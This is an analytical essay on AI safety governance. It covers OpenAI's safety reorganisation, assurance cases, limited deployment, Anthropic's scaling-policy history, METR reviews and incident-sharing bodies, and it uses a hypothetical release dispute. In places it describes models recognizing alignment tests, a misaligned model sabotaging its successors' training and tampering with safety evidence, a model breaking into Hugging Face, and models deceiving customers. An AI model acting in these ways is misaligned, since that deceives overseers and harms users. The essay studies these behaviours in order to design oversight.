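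However, Chen's reasons justify early access, which a safety team can have without sharing a boss with research. The Aerospace Corporation's engineers similarly joined early without reporting to the rocket builders. Critics of the July change pointed out that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately.

Glaese now has to weigh research progress against safety herself, much as the Shuttle's program manager did before 2003. She may do it well, since she can settle disputes quickly and has a rank that a separate safety chief might lack. But if she decides in favor of speed, safety staff who object must either appeal to her again or go to her superiors.

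### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team's job was to work out whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. According to the article, OpenAI gave responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and called the change streamlining.

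OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18 (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, and that all of them reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at the time of the denial.

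The two sides disagree more about the word "disbanded" than about the facts. Neither disputes that different senior people now handle the different risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI. He was at least the team's third leader since late 2023.

If OpenAI's account is right, the people who assess these risks still report to a head of safety, which gives them more independence than reporting to product managers would. But under the July arrangement the head of safety reports to the executive who also runs research, so in either account the assessors' reporting line leads to that executive.

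The Next Web makes a fair argument for spreading safety work across teams. A central team can become a place where warnings are recorded but not acted on, while an expert who sits with the engineers can get a problem fixed the same day. The drawback is that nobody may be responsible for assessing the risks together. A model that is slightly worrying in biology, hacking and self-improvement could pass three separate reviews, when one team looking at all three might have stopped it. Jain could assess the combined risks herself if she has the time.

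OpenAI's August slowdown came after the reported change, so the company could still stop work without the old structure.

### Overlap as the price of competence

NASA drew its technical authorities, both the warrant holders and their successors, from the same disciplines as the project engineers they judged. It relied on separate funding and separate bosses for independence. It accepted that their training would overlap and never tried to find authorities who thought differently.

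A safety expert with training similar to the product team's may share some of its blind spots, but can still find more hazards than an outsider. Suppose the team has overlooked 100 serious hazards. The expert might find 40 of them, while an inspector from another industry who knows nothing about machine learning might find 10.

Finding a hazard is of little use unless the reviewer then insists that it be addressed. In an invented example, a company's safety expert finds 40 hazards, and an inspector whom nobody at the company can punish finds 10. If the expert's job depends on the product team, she might raise only half of her findings, or 20. With her own boss and budget, she might raise 90 percent, or 36. The inspector raises all 10. With these numbers, the company gains most by protecting the expert, and the inspector would be the better choice only if the expert kept quiet about more than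 three-quarters of what she found.

The company would do even better to employ both, as Robinson's proposal implies. If everyone trained in machine learning overlooks the 10 hazards the inspector raises, the two together would raise 46.

Shared training is a bigger problem in AI than it was at NASA. A burst test will expose a wrong formula even if the tank engineer and the manager both believe it. But if safety researchers and product teams both wrongly believe that a certain test reveals deception, there is no equivalent of the burst test to expose the mistake before release. Because AI has few settled tests, it has more need of people who doubt its assumptions, but fewer ways to tell which of them are right.

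The fourth premise is therefore strongest on knowledge, because a reviewer who shared none of the product team's knowledge could not judge its work. Its claims about reporting lines and money describe choices companies have made. In July, OpenAI could have given Chen's safety teams their earlier role and kept them under a separate executive with a separate budget. Personal interest is harder to change. A developer could pay its safety reviewers in cash instead of shares, but it might then struggle to hire them, since the same few people could earn far more by building the models.

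## Ways to make safety decisions binding without settled standards

A safety lead with a separate reporting line and budget still has to persuade others, unless a rule determines what happens when she can't. At least five arrangements could supply such a rule while the science remains disputed. A developer could be required to argue that a model is safe before releasing it, limit the model's use until better evidence arrives, or set danger thresholds in advance. It could also be required to submit to outside reviewers and auditors, or to follow standards that an industry body writes after incidents. All five leave room for judgment, but they differ in who exercises it and what happens during a dispute.

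Suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 1. The model has passed its alignment tests, but in many transcripts it shows signs of recognizing them as tests. The safety lead wants to wait until April 1 so that her team can build tests that look more like real work. The product lead replies that nobody has shown that recognizing the tests changed the model's behavior, and neither lead can prove the other wrong by March 1.

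### A case for safety before release

An assurance case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach that treats a system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer writes the case, another party reviews it, and the board or a regulator decides. The case must state an objective, argue that the model meets it, support each argument with evidence, and specify the conditions under which the conclusion holds. The paper's example objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. Nobody can measure a risk that small for a frontier model, so a real case would have to rely on cruder arguments.

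In the March dispute, the product lead would have to argue in writing, roughly, that the model behaved well in the tests and that the tests show how it behaves in real use. Signs that the model recognized the tests weaken that second claim. If the safety lead persuades the reviewer and the board that the claim is unsupported, the model stays unreleased on March 1, and she does not have to prove that it misbehaves. It may also stay unreleased on April 1, because the default has no end date and her team may fail to build a test that the model mistakes for real work. The product lead could instead argue that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model were misaligned, which might well be the better argument.

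The rule bars the company from releasing a model without an accepted safety case, but someone has to decide whether to accept it. A chief executive who has promised customers a model in March may accept a weak case.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 resembles an assurance case. Anthropic divided its argument about misalignment into eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so a critic can see which claim to attack. The report also includes a review of this assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude. But under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic can release a model without waiting for a new Risk Report, although it publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable. Anthropic also has not promised to meet its own recommended standard, a "strong argument" for safety, regardless of what its competitors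 do.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three safety-assurance researchers, criticizes AI developers and alignment researchers for borrowing the name of the assurance case but leaving out much of the method. Aerospace engineers base the argument that an airplane is safe on decisions they made throughout its design. They test engines against bird strikes, but they don't argue that the airplane is safe because it didn't crash in testing. Assurance cases for AI mostly start from a finished model and rely on testers having found nothing dangerous in it. One published template uses only test evidence to support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, and gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

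An assurance case written after the decision is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps the product. AI developers justify assurance cases by citing the record of other industries, but the researchers argue that developers can't claim that record if they don't use those industries' methods.

This criticism applies to the March dispute. A case that the product lead writes in February can rest only on the final tests, which are the evidence in doubt. If the developer had started the case before training, it could also cite what it did to avoid rewarding deception, and it would probably have planned for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

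Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that assurance cases work, even in other industries, although most practitioners think they do. Critics in those industries have long complained that assurance cases give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review.

### Limited use until the evidence arrives

The developer could avoid choosing between March 1 and April 1 by releasing the model to a few customers and widening its use as evidence comes in, as the Navy did with its interim depth limits. The product lead would get a release in March, and the safety lead would get a month of data from real use, which tests can't provide if the model recognizes them. The model might still notice that it was being monitored, but it would be doing real work.

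A month in which monitors find no serious misbehavior could justify expanding a release from 1,000 customers to perhaps 20,000, but not to everyone. Suppose the 1,000 customers each give the model ten tasks a day for 30 days, or 300,000 tasks in all. If monitors find no serious misbehavior in *n* tasks, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, which here is 1 in 100,000. If the full release would bring 100 million tasks a day, that rate would still allow 1,000 serious failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the monitors catch everything and that later customers will use the model in the same way.

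The arrangement binds the company to a limit, but somebody has to decide when to lift it. If the limit expires on April 1 unless the safety lead objects, she still has to win the argument for keeping it, whereas if it lasts until she lifts it, the product lead has to convince her to do so.

A limit on the number of users works badly if it leaves out the most dangerous use. Anthropic notes in its policy that, for now, the danger of sabotage by a misaligned model is probably greatest inside AI companies, where the model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about its own safety. A developer that allowed only 1,000 customers but let thousands of its own employees use the model freely would be limiting the less dangerous use.

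Anthropic has begun a small experiment with limits on internal use. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models' capabilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

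Two weeks allows little more than a preliminary evaluation. The evaluation group METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the model's release (METR, 2026). In June, METR could not establish an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with the tasks it had ready (METR, 2026). If the evidence has not arrived by day 14 and Anthropic does not extend the wait, it will have learned little from waiting.

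### Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to 2026

A company can commit in advance to add particular safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. This lets it debate the threshold before a release date is at stake. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to publish such a policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched more dangerous capabilities with stricter safeguards. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

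| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Published the levels and the commitment to pause |
| October 2024 | Stopped specifying tests in advance, and required a case that a model was far enough from each threshold |
| March 2025 | Dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and activated ASL-3 safeguards |
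| February 2026 | Stopped defining safeguards for future levels, moved its most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, and dropped the commitment to pause |
| July 2026 | Decided that steady progress in AI would not cross its threshold for automated research, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools |

Anthropic had reasons for the changes it made before 2026. For example, it thought the threats ASL-3 addressed did not depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. Still, most of the changes gave the company more freedom to decide later what its thresholds required.

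Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite in February 2026.

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
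- Governments had moved slowly, so the company could not count on laws that would hold its competitors to the same safeguards.
- It might be impossible for one company to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it more enthusiastically than Anthropic's announcement did. He argued that the old rule distorted the company's judgment. Staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold, because declaring one crossed could have forced Anthropic to pause alone. He disliked that pressure, though he did not think staff had made unreasonable calls. He also thought that demanding but achievable goals drive safety work better than distant ones. Staff across the company had worked hard to make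 ASL-3 protections against misuse succeed, but nobody knew where to begin with ASL-4.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the AI governance research center GovAI, reacted badly to the change at first but then became more favorable. They pointed out that the old commitment had always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

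They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also thought the company could have promised more in exchange, such as board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this literally, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them. Critics argue that a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic, by its own announcement, dropped the commitment before its models reached the higher levels. They also warn that the eleven other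 companies with similar frameworks may now weaken theirs without adding the Risk Reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

Events in November 2026 gave both sides some support. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the finding on what the company expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Karnofsky could say that Anthropic admitted this readily because the admission no longer forced it to pause. A critic could say that Anthropic removed the penalty less than nine months before it would have applied.

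Under Anthropic's current policy, a model that meets the threshold calls for ambitious security projects, close monitoring of the company's own AI development and outside review. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in developing such a model but cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and he said he would extend it if the work was not going well enough by January. The delay is a real sacrifice in a race where, by his account, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, although Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning. But he presented the delay as voluntary, so he could end it by changing his mind.

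The effect of a threshold in the March dispute depends on what the company wrote down beforehand. Suppose it had decided a year earlier that a test result does not count if the model shows signs of recognition in more than 20 percent of transcripts. A reading of 24 percent would then stop the release, and the product lead would have to dispute the measurement. He might try, because the sign is a faint signal inside the model and the staff who take the next reading would know which answer he wanted. If the company had written down only a pass mark for the alignment tests, the model would have passed and would be released on March 1. This second case is more likely, because few people anticipate the right problem a year ahead.

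### Reviewers and auditors

External review requires a company to show its reasoning to someone it doesn't employ. Anthropic must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version omits such information.

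Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not demanded a review of the August report, and thought it should demand one next time.

On a narrow reading, the first condition does not make the review compulsory, even though Anthropic has met the threshold. The condition concerns a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its November finding on models it expected to build. The company did not think that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain.

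Anthropic has voluntarily sought outside reviews. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review beside the original and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR could challenge Anthropic's argument but had no power over its models.

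The next round was a closer call. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have influenced the company, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon reach that point.

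The public could not check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's control over what reviewers publish has also varied. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Mythos 5.1. It could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Under the formal procedure in Anthropic's policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company.

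The larger weakness is that the reviewers' comments normally arrive after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic sends the reviewers a Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. If the developer in the March dispute followed this procedure, it could release the model on March 1 and receive a critical review in early April. The safety lead would get her month of scrutiny while customers were already using the model. Anthropic hopes to complete future reviews before the board sees the report. A developer could go further by forbidding release until the reviewers had reported, which would give the safety lead roughly the delay she wanted, whatever the reviewers concluded.

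An internal auditor of the kind Gomez and colleagues proposed in December 2025 would have better access than METR, without having to negotiate for it. In the March dispute, the auditor could find out whether anyone had skipped a required test, left the safety lead out of a meeting or given the board a misleading summary of her objection. But if the company's rules let the product lead decide, the auditor would report that the decision followed the rules. Anthropic hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, and that review has the same limitation.

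### Standards from shared incidents

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but realized their mistake in time. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor wanted to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, they made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

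American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of such events, tells its members what to change, and sends teams to inspect and grade their plants. INPO can't close a plant. Its influence comes from the other utilities, which know that one more accident could turn the public against all of them, and from a federal regulator, which can order a closure.

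Aviation has a similar body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which airlines, manufacturers, unions and the US government formed in the late 1990s. Its members study accidents and near misses, agree on remedies and adopt them voluntarily. The team reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent over about ten years. Better aircraft and navigation would have brought some of that improvement anyway, but the team helped the safest equipment and training spread faster.

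An AI body of this kind would write standards without waiting for a theory of how models work. For example, after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the body could have required every developer to isolate hacking tests from the internet. Its members would still use their judgment to choose which incidents deserved a rule, and a reluctant member could argue for a weak one.

Competition makes it harder for AI developers to share information about failures. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had little to lose by telling a plant in another state about a faulty valve, but AI developers sell to the same customers, and details of a failure may show how a company trains its models. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted evidence because the evidence could help other developers move faster. An industry body would need staff its members trusted with such details, and probably a regulator to penalize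 members who withheld them.

In the March dispute, the body would help only if something had already gone wrong elsewhere. If another developer had reported that a model recognized its tests, passed them and then deceived customers, the body might already require tests based on real work. The safety lead could cite that requirement to get the month she wants. Without such an incident, the company would release its model on March 1, and that model might cause the incident that leads to the rule. Waiting for an incident is tolerable when a company can survive the failure and study it, but not when the failure is a catastrophe. If a model deceives people successfully, there may also be no incident to report.

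### Who can change a rule, and when

Rules written early in a science can do harm. The safety lead might persuade her company to adopt the 20 percent limit on test recognition, and a year later researchers might find that recognizing tests hardly affects a model's behavior, or that the signal was measuring something else. The company would be delaying good models for no reason. Karnofsky's experience suggests a worse effect, which is that staff who think a rule is unreasonable will follow its wording but neglect its purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also warns against turning assurance cases into fixed standards, because engineers are supposed to revise a case as they learn.

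But a rule does not bind a company that can revise it at will. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, which is a real check, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Under the same procedure, the product lead could propose on February 20 that the limit rise from 20 to 30 percent. If the executives and the board agreed, the reading of 24 percent would be within the limit on March 1. The product lead might be right about the science, but nobody could tell whether the evidence or the release date had persuaded the board.

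A company could guard against this by applying each rule change only to models whose training starts after the change. Nobody could then rewrite a rule to release the model in dispute. A bad rule would still delay that model unnecessarily, perhaps by a month, but it wouldn't delay models trained after the rule was corrected. If waiting would do serious harm, the board could grant a waiver for that model and record its reasons, which is more honest than changing the rule for all models.

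Bad science is also a bigger worry for some parts of a rule than for others. The choice of test and the 20 percent figure will probably need revision every year. The rule that a model stays on limited use until the safety lead lifts the limit contains no science that could go out of date. It could be a bad rule if she were incompetent or far too cautious, but people could judge that without settling what recognition means. A company can therefore keep its default and the names of the people who may override it fairly stable while its researchers revise the tests.

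A board that wants to release a model can change or waive its company's own safety rules, and only someone outside the company can prevent that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed federal legislation with requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the pace of development. Such a law would be harder to revise than any company policy, so choosing the wrong test would do more damage. Legislators could more safely require that a disputed model stay in limited use until a named official accepts the case for release, and leave the choice of tests to people who can change them.
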